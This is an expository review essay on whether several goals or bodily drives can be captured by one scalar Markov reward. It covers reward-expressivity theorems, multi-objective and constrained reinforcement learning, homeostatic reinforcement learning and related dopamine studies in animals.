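Some safety goals concern what an agent could do, not only what it does. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal. For example, an animal may want to avoid any place from which it couldn't get back to its burrow, whether or not it ever needs to. In a known landscape, a designer can list the places with no way home and penalise them. But no single Markov reward works in every landscape, since a flood can cut off a place that used to be safe. Skalse and Abate suggest that the agent learn separately how well it could get home from each place, and that its reward depend on this estimate.

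### Acceptable and unacceptable policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study three kinds of goal in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*: sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, and rankings of sequences of steps. For each kind, they found goals that no Markov reward can express.

The main counterexample has two places and two actions. Suppose the animal alternates between two clearings and can forage or drink in each. It accepts either policy that forages in one clearing and drinks in the other. A policy's value is the sum of the contributions from its actions in the two clearings. Together, the two acceptable policies have the same four contributions as the two unacceptable ones, which forage in both clearings or drink in both. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, then so do the unacceptable ones.

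Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they are all better than the unacceptable ones. A reward can meet this standard for an animal that accepts anything except drinking in both clearings, because rewarding foraging more than drinking makes that policy the worst. The standard still can't be met for the animal that must forage in one clearing and drink in the other. Its two acceptable policies have the same combined value as its two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both unacceptable ones.

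For a finite environment, an efficient method can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. Abel and colleagues applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

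Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks when several rewards can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but a single reward can't. An acceptable policy's expected total of each reward must reach that reward's threshold, though the policy doesn't have to be optimal, and every unacceptable policy must miss at least one threshold.

One of Miura's examples solves the problem of the two clearings. Drinking earns the pair of rewards (1, −1), and foraging earns (0, 0). The discount factor is 0.9, and the thresholds are 2 and −8.

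| Policy | Total of reward 1 | Total of reward 2 | Meets both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage in both clearings | 0 | 0 | No |
| Forage in the first, drink in the second | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Drink in the first, forage in the second | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Drink in both clearings | 10 | −10 | No |

The thresholds require the animal to drink enough but not too much. A single threshold on how much it drinks could set a minimum or a maximum, but not both.

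The general conditions are geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a reward with a threshold is a flat boundary, or hyperplane, with the acceptable policies on one side. Miura proved that:

- one reward is enough exactly when no mixture of acceptable points coincides with a mixture of unacceptable points;
- several rewards are enough exactly when no single unacceptable point is a mixture of acceptable points.

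In the example, one reward is not enough because the average visit counts of the two acceptable policies are the same as those of the two unacceptable ones. Several rewards are always enough if none of the policies involve random choices and no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. The number of rewards needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies.

This is weaker support for separate drives than it may seem. Both rewards in the example measure drinking, with opposite signs, so the difference comes from having two thresholds rather than two kinds of benefit. With ten clearings, there would be 1,024 ways to assign foraging and drinking, and the guarantee might require hundreds of rewards that correspond to no recognisable need.

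### A constraint that breaks two axioms

Bowling and colleagues connect constraints to the axioms for a scalar reward. In their example, an agent chooses L or R twice. Its two rewards can stand for food gained and the change in its body water.

| Choices | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent wants as much food as possible on average, as long as its average change in water is not negative. It prefers any lottery that meets this requirement to any that doesn't.

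Let A be a coin toss between RL and RR, and let B be LL. A gives 0.5 of food and 0 of water on average, so it meets the requirement. B gives 1 of food but −1 of water, so it doesn't, and the agent prefers A. Now give each option a 50% chance of being replaced by RR. A becomes (0.25, 0.5) and B becomes (0.5, 0). Both now meet the requirement, and B gives more food, so the agent prefers B. This reversal violates independence, which requires that adding the same possibility to both options, with the same probability, leave the preference unchanged.

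Continuity also fails when A stays the same, B is a coin toss between LR and RR, which gives (0, 0), and C is LL. Bowling and colleagues print RR for C, but RR meets the water requirement, and their argument needs a history that doesn't. The agent prefers A to B and B to C. If it gets A with probability p and C otherwise, its average change in water is −(1 − p), which is negative unless p is exactly 1. Any chance of C therefore makes the mixture worse than B, while A for certain is better than B, so no value of p makes the agent indifferent between the mixture and B.

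Like other rules about averages, the requirement makes most sense for an animal that faces the same lottery many times.

### What counts as capturing a goal

These results hold a single reward to different standards.

| Result | What a single reward has to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate on weighted sums | The ranking of all policies, including random ones |
| Skalse and Abate on risk | The ranking of all possible sequences of steps |
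| Abel and colleagues on acceptable policies | The acceptable policies as the only optimal ones or, more loosely, as better than all the others |
| Miura | The acceptable policies as the only ones that reach a threshold |
| Bowling and colleagues | Preferences between all lotteries over histories |

The easiest standard to meet is that the reward makes one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that some scalar reward does this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The reward is 0 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. A Markov reward can't make an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy, because any Markov reward that makes the mixture optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

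This reply to the critics is correct but not very useful, because whoever writes the reward must already know what the agent should do in every state. The reward contains no information about food or water, so the animal would keep going to the stream even if the stream dried up.

A large enough weight can also reproduce the best policy under a lexicographic rule, as long as the numbers of states and actions are finite. If food has a weight of 3 and water a weight of 1, foraging scores 6, grazing 3.6 and drinking 2, which is the correct order when food comes first. But an animal that forages with a probability of 42% and otherwise drinks scores 3.68, which is more than grazing, although it gets less food on average (0.84 instead of 0.9). A larger weight on food would correct this case, but not others in which the average amounts of food are closer. Choosing the weight also requires knowing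 roughly how large the totals can be.

The rest of the ranking still matters because an agent in a complex environment may never find the best policy. Pitis made this point about discount factors, and Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard for the same reason.

### Adding the past to the state

The strongest defence of a single reward is to add more of the past to the state, as with the animal that likes variety in its meals. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet received it. This reward is Markov only if the state records unanswered requests. It may not be clear in advance what the state needs to record, so the paper also describes algorithms that learn this from experience.

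Several rewards can be handled in the same way. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which an agent first receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4), each with probability one half. The agent then chooses one of the same two rewards, and its score is the smaller of its two totals. An agent that remembers its first reward chooses the other one and always ends with (4, 4), for a score of 4. An agent without this memory picks the same reward again half the time and scores 0, so its average is 2.

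A single number is enough if the state includes the totals so far. The reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the smaller total. An animal that forages and then drinks earns 0 for foraging and 2 for drinking, and now prefers this to grazing twice.

However, adding the past to the state helps only when preferences violate just the fifth axiom, which concerns time. It can't produce a scalar ranking for preferences that violate independence or continuity, because the utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can already depend on the entire history. So it works for a max-min rule applied to what the animal actually receives, but not for one applied to averages. Under the averaged rule, foraging and drinking each score 0 and a coin toss between them scores 1, but no expected utility can rank a toss above both of its outcomes.

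Even then, extra state can produce the right behaviour without reproducing the ranking. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with three places, which could be an animal's nest, a feeding ground on one side of it and a stream on the other. From the nest, the animal must go to one of the other two places, where it can stay or return to the nest. It has to spend at least a third of its time at the feeding ground and at least a third at the stream, and wants to spend the rest in the nest.

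No fixed weights produce this behavior. Suppose a step in the nest is worth 1 and a step at the feeding ground or the stream is worth v. If v is below 1, the animal returns to the nest after every step away and spends half its time there, which is too much. If v is above 1, it never goes back to the nest. If v is 1, all policies earn the same reward, so the animal has no reason to choose one over another. If the feeding ground and the stream have different values, the animal neglects the less valuable one.

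Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the weights change and include them in the state. After each period, the agent updates the weight on each requirement:

new weight = old weight − η × (average reward in the period − target), or 0 if this is negative

Here η is the size of the adjustment. If η is 0.5 and the animal spends a whole period at the feeding ground, the weight on food falls by 0.33 and the weight on water rises by 0.17. The agent learns in advance the best policy for each combination of weights, then switches between these policies as the weights change. It provably meets all its targets in the long run, provided that some policy exceeds them all. Its time in the nest also comes close to the best possible, and closer if η is small. The weights have to keep changing because no single policy learned this way is sure to meet the targets. Much like hunger, each weight rises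 while a need goes unmet and falls once the animal has attended to it.

Other methods add to the state a running record of how far the agent is from violating a constraint. One earlier method sets the reward to minus infinity after a violation, which the agent cannot trade off against food as it could a finite number. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a limited penalty instead, which makes it possible to prove bounds on both the lost reward and the total violation.

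Vamplew and Foale's paper is mainly about a practical drawback of adding past rewards to the state. An agent whose choices depend on its past rewards has to keep measuring them after it has finished learning, when an ordinary agent no longer needs its reward. Researchers have used thermal cameras and motion sensors to train robots to handle liquids and fold clothes, but this equipment might not be available where the robots are later used.

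Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but a prediction can lose the information the agent needs. In their example, the model would predict the average, (2, 2), whichever reward the agent had received first, and the agent's average score would again be 2. If the agent also had a safe alternative worth (3, 3), it should take that instead, but it will learn to do so only if it trains with the predicted rewards from the start. Animals largely avoid this problem for food and water because the state of their bodies reflects how much they have already eaten and drunk.

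### How many trade-offs do weighted sums find?

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested what weighted sums miss in practice. In their first environment, a submarine searches for treasure. The more valuable treasures are further away, and the submarine loses 1 point for every step it takes. Of the ten Pareto-optimal trade-offs, those between the two extremes lie in a dip, as grazing does.

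The researchers compared three learners. The first used weighted sums. The second used the Chebyshev rule, which sets an ideal value for each reward, multiplies the distance from each ideal by a weight, and chooses the option whose largest weighted distance is smallest. With an ideal of 2 for both food and water and equal weights, this rule would select grazing. The third, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and is designed to learn all the Pareto-optimal policies at once. The two weighted learners trained separately on 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 time steps each. The researchers averaged all results over ten runs.

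| Learner | Trade-offs found, out of 10 | Hypervolume, out of 801.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev rule | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

The weighted sums found only the nearest and most distant treasures, as the theory predicts. These two trade-offs still reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, which measures the range of outcomes that the discovered trade-offs match or beat. How much the missing options matter therefore depends on whether anyone needs a trade-off between the two extremes.

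The Chebyshev rule can in principle select options in a dip, so its poor result needs another explanation. Shah and Jeewa observed that both learners with weights found some trade-offs early in training and later lost them. The Chebyshev learner may have done poorly partly because it applied its rule only to expected future rewards, without adding those it had already collected. Vamplew and Foale note that learners of this type may need the past rewards to choose well, even in an environment with no randomness.

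In the second environment, the agent moved through four rooms and collected three kinds of object. Nobody knows the full set of best trade-offs for this environment, and it was too large for Pareto Q-learning. Each of the other learners trained on 64 settings of the weights. This time the weighted sums did better, finding 12 trade-offs against 9 for the Chebyshev rule according to the results table, or 14 against 11 according to the text. The two learners found no trade-offs in common, and most of the 64 settings produced no new ones.

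## Can changing needs be turned into a single reward?

In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agent, the weight on a need rises while that need goes unmet. This is close to an idea the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943, that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a drive. His drive reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it left some ordinary behaviour unexplained. Researchers have since rebuilt it within reinforcement learning as a formula that turns several changing needs into one reward.

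### From Hull to a formula

In Hull's theory, a need is the body's departure from its best state, and a drive is the process that turns this need into action (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Hull considered drive reduction a central cause of learning, according to *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017).

Critics pointed out that animals often act before they need anything, for example by shivering at a signal that cold is coming. Animals also work for things that don't themselves reduce any drive, such as a light that signals food. Food that goes straight into a vein relieves hunger without acting as a reward.

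Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, kept Hull's main idea and added an agent that learns the long-term consequences of its actions. They describe the body as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a setpoint marked by a star. The drive function measures how far the whole list is from its setpoints:

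D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control the shape of the function. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive level D:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose the animal's setpoints for food and water are both 10, and its current levels are 9 for food and 4 for water, so it is a little hungry and very thirsty. With n = m = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the setpoints, which is √(1² + 6²) = 6.08. Drinking raises water to 6 and lowers the distance to √(1² + 4²) = 4.12, so the reward is 1.96. Foraging raises food to 11, which leaves the distance unchanged, so the reward is zero.

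| Activity | At (9, 4) | At (4, 9) | At (9, 9) | At (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 0 | 1.96 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Drink | 1.96 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Graze on wet leaves | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.27 | −1.27 |

The drive function is the same in all four columns, and only the animal's condition differs. This makes precise the claim that an animal's drives can be stable while the value of each activity keeps changing.

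The table also shows that a single reward can represent several needs if the state includes the animal's internal condition. Grazing is the best choice at (9, 9), even though no fixed weighted sum of food and water would select it. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when nothing is added to the state.

Straight-line distance models fullness poorly, however. If food is already at 10 and water is at 4, each of the next three drinks gives a reward of exactly 2, even though the animal is less thirsty each time. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n to be greater than m, and both to be greater than 1. With the common choice of n = 4 and m = 3, the three drinks give rewards of 4.55, 3.83 and 2.52.

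These exponents also make a large shortage raise the drive level by more than several small ones, so the animal prefers a steady supply to a risky one with the same average. They make one need lower the value of satisfying another, too. Straight-line distance also has this effect, since a drink worth 1.96 at (9, 4) is worth only 1.27 at (4, 4). Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

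### Why the reward keeps the body stable

An animal that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to its setpoints. To see why, write D₀ for the drive level at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the levels after each step. The discounted total of the rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive level appears twice, once as a cost and once, a step later, as a slightly smaller gain. Collecting the terms gives

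total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the total reward is highest when the discounted sum of the later drive levels is lowest. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves the same result for continuous time.

The proof works only if γ is less than 1. Without discounting, the intermediate drive levels cancel, so only the first and last affect the total reward. The following table compares three ways for an animal to bring its drive level from 6 to 0.

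| Course | Drive levels | Total reward if γ = 1 | Total reward if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover at once | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait for two steps | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 6 | 4.86 |
| Get much worse, then recover | 6, 20, 0, 0 | 6 | 4 |

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this explains why animals discount future rewards, since an animal that didn't would have no reason to avoid the third course. But the result depends on defining reward as a change in the drive level. If the reward at each step were −D, maximising its sum over a fixed period would minimise total deviation without discounting, so the proof doesn't show that keeping a body stable requires discounting.

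The objective also allows deviations that help later. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin give the example of fever, in which the body temporarily raises its temperature above normal to fight an infection and so return its immune signals to normal. Hull's theory had difficulty explaining such deviations because they increase drive at first.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) generalises the approach. It adds a "stock" to the state, which is a running record of past rewards with an adjustable starting value. The paper lists several uses for the stock, including keeping several totals near a target. In the video game Pong, one trained agent could reach different final scores depending on its starting stock. The target worked much like a setpoint, since more points were not always better.

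### Warm rats and thirsty birds

Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reanalyse, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal. Their temperature dropped on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

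Keramati and Gutkin's simulated rat could respond to the signal by warming up or by doing nothing. It learned to warm up because this kept its temperature closer to the setpoint over the next 24 hours. The simulation shows that a learner with this reward can learn to choose the warming response, although the researchers supplied that response as an option.

In a second experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and later slowed down as their thirst faded, while the second group never switched.

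To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal uses taste to estimate how what it swallows will affect its body, and calculates its reward from that estimate. Water that bypasses the mouth has no taste, so it produces no reward, even though it still relieves thirst. The same assumption explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes nutritious but contains no calories. It also weakens the proof, which holds only if the estimates are correct on average. An animal that misjudges its food can get plenty of reward while its body drifts away from the setpoints.

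### Salt, hunger and dopamine

Keramati and Gutkin also propose that brains calculate this reward. The evidence mainly concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Many neuroscientists think that short bursts of dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on the appetite for salt. Rats normally avoid very salty water but drink it eagerly when they lack sodium. They also drink lithium chloride, which tastes like sodium to them but doesn't restore their sodium level. They mostly ignore potassium chloride.

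The researchers first fitted their model to rats' choices between two bottles in a ten-minute test. When offered sodium and potassium, the rats took about 10% of their total intake from the potassium bottle. The researchers then compared the model's prediction errors with dopamine recordings they had not used for fitting. In five sodium-depleted rats, the first five infusions of salt water into the mouth had produced larger dopamine responses than the next five, and the model's prediction errors also shrank. In both the model and the recordings, sodium and lithium produced a clear response, but potassium did not.

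The match is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds. Duriez and colleagues built the similar taste of sodium and lithium into the model, and scaled the simulated and recorded responses so that the largest in each comparison equalled 1. With so few rats, the lack of a significant difference between the model and the data is weak evidence that they agree. The model also has only one need, so it can't show whether the brain combines several needs.

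In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine neurons while animals saw signals for food and for water in the same session. The groups of neurons that responded to the two signals overlapped. Stimulating AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, increased the responses to food signals but not to water signals.

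Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that AgRP neurons also suppress dopamine responses to rewards other than food. The neurons increase the response to food by reducing the inhibition that normally holds it back, and do not trigger dopamine release themselves. This fits the drive function well, which makes food more valuable to a hungry animal and other rewards less valuable. But a brain could produce the same pattern without calculating a distance from its setpoints.

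### Simulated animals that feed themselves

In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, the body's state stays the same while the agent does nothing. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, let the body's state change continuously. Their simulated agent lives in a square with two resources and must also manage muscle fatigue and a need for sleep. It learned to keep its internal quantities in balance.

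In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) went further and trained a simulated four-legged animal that had to learn to walk before it could eat. It controlled eight joints and lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, each colour supplying a different nutrient. The setpoint for each nutrient was 0, and the animal died if either level went below −1 or above 1. Eating a ball added 0.1 to that nutrient's level, and each time step of a twentieth of a second subtracted 0.00015 from both levels. An animal that started at its setpoints and never ate would die after about five and a half minutes.

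The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the setpoints, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting the body. Training for each version of the animal used up to 150 million time steps, or about 87 days of simulated life.

The researchers then offered the trained animals food with a fixed and often unbalanced mixture of the two nutrients. Biologists have observed locusts respond to unbalanced food in three ways. The table shows what each response would mean for an animal that needed 10 units of nutrients A and B but could find only food with three times as much A as B.

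| Response | A eaten | B eaten | How the simulated body produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get as close to the target as possible | 12 | 4 | Each nutrient level rises and falls separately |
| Make the excess equal the shortage | 15 | 5 | An excess of one nutrient makes up for a lack of the other |
| Regulate A and ignore B | 10 | 3.3 | The level of B never leaves its setpoint |

The researchers changed only the animal's metabolism, and all three patterns appeared with the same reward function. A single scalar reward can therefore lead to quite different diets in different bodies.

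In another test, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues kept the first kind of metabolism but changed the weights on the needs, giving the blue nutrient 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as much weight as the red one. As the ratio increased, the animals controlled the red nutrient less well, and their feeding shifted from the first pattern in the table towards the third. The averages include only animals that survived the test, and the researchers omitted the results for some food mixtures because so few animals survived.

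### Reading the body

A reward that depends on the body's condition is useful only if the agent can detect that condition. *Homeostasis after injury* models an agent that has to infer its condition from incomplete and noisy signals from its body. An animal's state, in the reinforcement learning sense, may therefore include only its best guess about how dehydrated it is.

In *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* (2024), Uchida, Hikida and colleagues simulated animals that underestimate or exaggerate their hunger. Each animal started with a nutrient level of 100 and a setpoint of 200. When the researchers weakened the hunger signal, the animals got less reward from each meal and ate less often.

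Because there was only one nutrient, the weaker signal multiplied every reward by the same factor and didn't change the best policy. The animals ate less because they chose partly at random, and smaller differences in value influenced their choices less. Two rewards that represent the same preferences can therefore produce different behaviour in an agent that computes with them.

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) treats accurate information about the body as a limited resource. Its agent uses active inference rather than learning from rewards, which means it acts to bring its sensations into line with its expectations. An agent that gave most of its attention to its most pressing need survived about twice as well as one that divided the same amount evenly. The researchers wrote the rule for directing attention by hand rather than having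 the agent learn it.

### Who chooses the setpoints and the exchange rate?

In the drive function, the choice of units determines how much food counts relative to water. Suppose the animal's condition is (6, 7), so it is 4 units short of food and 3 short of water. Foraging gives a reward of 1.39 and drinking gives 0.88, so the animal forages. If we measure the same water in half-units, the shortage becomes 6 and a drink supplies 4. Foraging now gives 0.89 and drinking gives 2.74, so the animal drinks, even though nothing about it has changed. Like a weighted sum, the formula needs to specify how much dehydration is as bad as a given amount of hunger.

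One answer is that survival sets this exchange rate. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin mention a proposal that the drive function reflects an animal's chance of survival in each condition. A shortage of water would count as much as a shortage of food if both were equally dangerous. The exchange rate would then be a fact about the body that biologists could in principle measure. But survival can't fully explain the rate, since parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young, as Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge.

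Keramati and Gutkin attribute the setpoints and exponents to evolution. Hamidi and Deacon object that this doesn't explain where goals first come from, because evolution needs organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. This is a fair criticism of the theory as an account of the origin of goals, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that an animal with given setpoints can have a single reward. Artificial agents have no evolutionary history, so their designers have to choose the parameters, as Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues did when they varied the weights from 1:1 to 16:1.

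Behaviour alone may not reveal an animal's setpoints either. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food. If the drive level is the squared distance from a single setpoint and each portion adds K to the body's level, this bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the setpoint by T / (2K). With a bonus of 4 and portions that each add 2, the animal eats as if its setpoint were 11 instead of 10, or as if it underestimated its level by 1. An observer who saw only its meals couldn't tell whether it liked the taste, had a higher setpoint or misjudged its level.

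### Curiosity and friendship

Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system in the body, and leave social rewards and novelty as a challenge for later work.

Some researchers have since extended setpoints to social life. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* gives an agent social variables alongside its physical ones, each with a setpoint, and lets the needs compete for control of behaviour. Loneliness fits this model reasonably well, since it can grow during isolation and fade in company. Friendship fits less well, because a stranger can't simply replace an absent friend the way nuts can replace berries for a hungry animal. One setpoint for hours of company would therefore leave out much of a friend's value.

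*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) studies agents that can sense a partner's internal condition as well as their own. Under a drive-reduction reward, sensing the partner's condition gives an agent no reason to help unless helping eventually benefits its own body. The partner's hunger matters in its own right only if it affects the agent's own drive level. That would be a kind of concern for others, and it wouldn't require a separate setpoint for friendship.

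Knowledge is harder to include because it doesn't deplete as body water does. An animal that has learned where the stream is usually still knows the next day. A setpoint for the rate of learning, with boredom below it and confusion above it, seems more plausible than one for the amount of knowledge. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin instead treat curiosity as an addition to the homeostatic reward that helps an agent explore and so meet its other needs. That may explain some curiosity, but not an interest in things that will never be useful.

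### Limits that kill

Hamidi and Deacon accept that a fixed drive function turns several drives into one number, but they object that bodies have lethal limits, so a drive is a minimum condition to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". This kind of constraint violates the independence axiom, so no single expected reward can represent it.

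The basic drive function handles lethal limits badly. Suppose the animal dies if its water falls to 2. At (10, 2), its distance from the setpoints is 8, the same as at (4.3, 4.3), where it is merely hungry and thirsty. With exponents of 4 and 3, the drive levels are 16 and about 12.7, so the first state ranks as worse but still isn't marked as fatal. If rewards stop at death, an animal that dies at a drive level of 16 also gets the same total reward as one that stays at that level forever.

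Keramati and Gutkin show that their agents tend to stay away from extreme conditions without having to experience them. They simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the setpoint and moved one unit at a time for 1,500 trials. The largest deviation any agent reached was 61. But the simulation had no lethal limit, and a limit at 50 would have killed at least one agent.

A designer could add a large penalty for dying. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, in a world without chance, any penalty above some finite size makes the agent avoid death whenever it can and otherwise behave as well as possible. The proof assumes a limit on how long an agent can last once death has become unavoidable.

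The necessary penalty can be very large for a short-sighted agent, because death may come long after the mistake that caused it. The formula for a sufficient penalty divides by γ once for each step of this delay. If death comes ten steps after the last chance to avoid it, this multiplies the penalty by about 2.9 when γ is 0.9, but by 1,024 when γ is 0.5. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that for agents that are rewarded for random choices and always keep some randomness, no finite penalty exactly reproduces the rule against failing.

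An infinite penalty is no better if every option carries some risk, because every option would then have an expected reward of minus infinity and the animal couldn't rank them. Ranking them by risk alone again produces the cautious animal in Shakerinava and colleagues' model, which eats only to avoid starving.

Penalties also can't enforce a risk limit above zero. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take a reward of 1 and then fail. Its risk limit lets it take the reward at most 10% of the time, so the best policy is to take it exactly 10% of the time. The agent always takes the reward if the penalty for failing is below 10, and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the reward is equally good, so the agent has no reason to stay within the limit.

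Hamidi and Deacon are therefore right that a steep penalty can't represent a survival budget. But a lethal limit is not such a budget, because an animal dies when its actual water level falls too low, not when its average level across possible outcomes does. The animal either survives or dies in each outcome, so an ordinary utility can represent the goal of staying alive, and a finite penalty can represent an animal that trades a small risk of death for more food. Hamidi and Deacon's argument would count against a single reward for animals if animals kept their risk of death below a fixed level however much food was on offer, but lethal limits alone do not show that they do.

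## How can an agent act on several values kept apart?

A drive function combines several needs into one reward, but the agent still has to learn what each action is worth in each bodily state. Animals can sometimes act correctly in a new state without practice. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth and another signalled very salty water, which they disliked. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state these rats had never been in. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting salt again.

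An agent that stores one value for each lever can't do this, because its value for the salt lever stays low until the agent tastes salt in its new condition. Millidge and colleagues propose that animals store a separate value for each kind of reward and combine these values only when choosing an action.

### One value for each need

In this model, the animal that forages and drinks would learn as follows:

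1. For each situation, it keeps one estimate of the food to come and another of the water to come, both discounted.
2. After each step, it calculates a prediction error for food, which is the food it received, plus γ times the food value of the new situation, minus the food value of the old one. It calculates a separate error for water in the same way.
3. It adjusts each value by a fraction of that value's own error.
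4. When it chooses, it weights the values by its current needs and adds them:

total value = hunger × food value + thirst × water value

When the animal becomes thirsty, the new weights immediately make it prefer drinking. An animal that had stored only the totals for its hungry state, 1.5 for foraging and 0.5 for drinking, would have to relearn them. If it corrected a tenth of the error on each try, it would have to try each activity seven times while thirsty before it valued drinking more than foraging.

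In the model of the salt experiment, the weight on salt is negative when the body has too much salt and positive when it has too little. When the simulated rats were short of salt, they approached the salt lever immediately, while a learner with one value per lever kept avoiding it. But Millidge and colleagues built a value for salt into the model and assumed that rats keep track of salt even when they don't want it. The real rats might also have planned ahead, by predicting that the lever would bring salt and that salt would now be good. Millidge and colleagues accept that planning could play a part, and claim only that a simpler mechanism is enough.

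They also consider the usual defence of a scalar reward, a single learner whose state includes hunger and thirst. Such a learner would have to discover how each need affects each value, and might have to do so again at every level of thirst. This objection concerns how quickly it learns. If the needs stay constant, their own model computes the same total values as an ordinary learner whose reward is the weighted sum.

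The model therefore shares the weakness of weighted sums, and the animal never grazes on wet leaves, although the drive function sometimes favoured grazing.

The basic version also learns equally well about food whether or not the animal is hungry, and real animals don't seem to. Fish chose a stimulus they had first met when hungry more often than an equally palatable one they had met when full. Millidge and colleagues therefore added a version that multiplies each prediction error by the current need, so that a hungry animal learns faster about food.

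### Nineteen dopamine neurons

If brains learn this way, different dopamine neurons should respond to different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published study that could test this prediction, and reanalysed its recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey. Each of five pictures signalled a certain amount of banana or juice. The monkey's earlier choices showed that it liked the largest amount of juice best and the larger piece of banana second best.

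Across neurons, responses to the best juice were almost uncorrelated with responses to the best banana. If all the neurons signalled one overall prediction error, those that responded strongly to one should also have responded strongly to the other. One neuron fired less than usual at the picture for the monkey's second favourite reward. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of a reward's value depended on whether it was banana or juice. At the 5% level the researchers used, chance alone would produce about one such neuron, and none of 1,000 random shuffles of the data produced as many as seven.

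Most of the neurons seemed to signal a mixture of the two errors, so the recordings don't fit the simplest version of the model, in which each neuron deals with one kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network can still learn the correct separate values from mixed signals.

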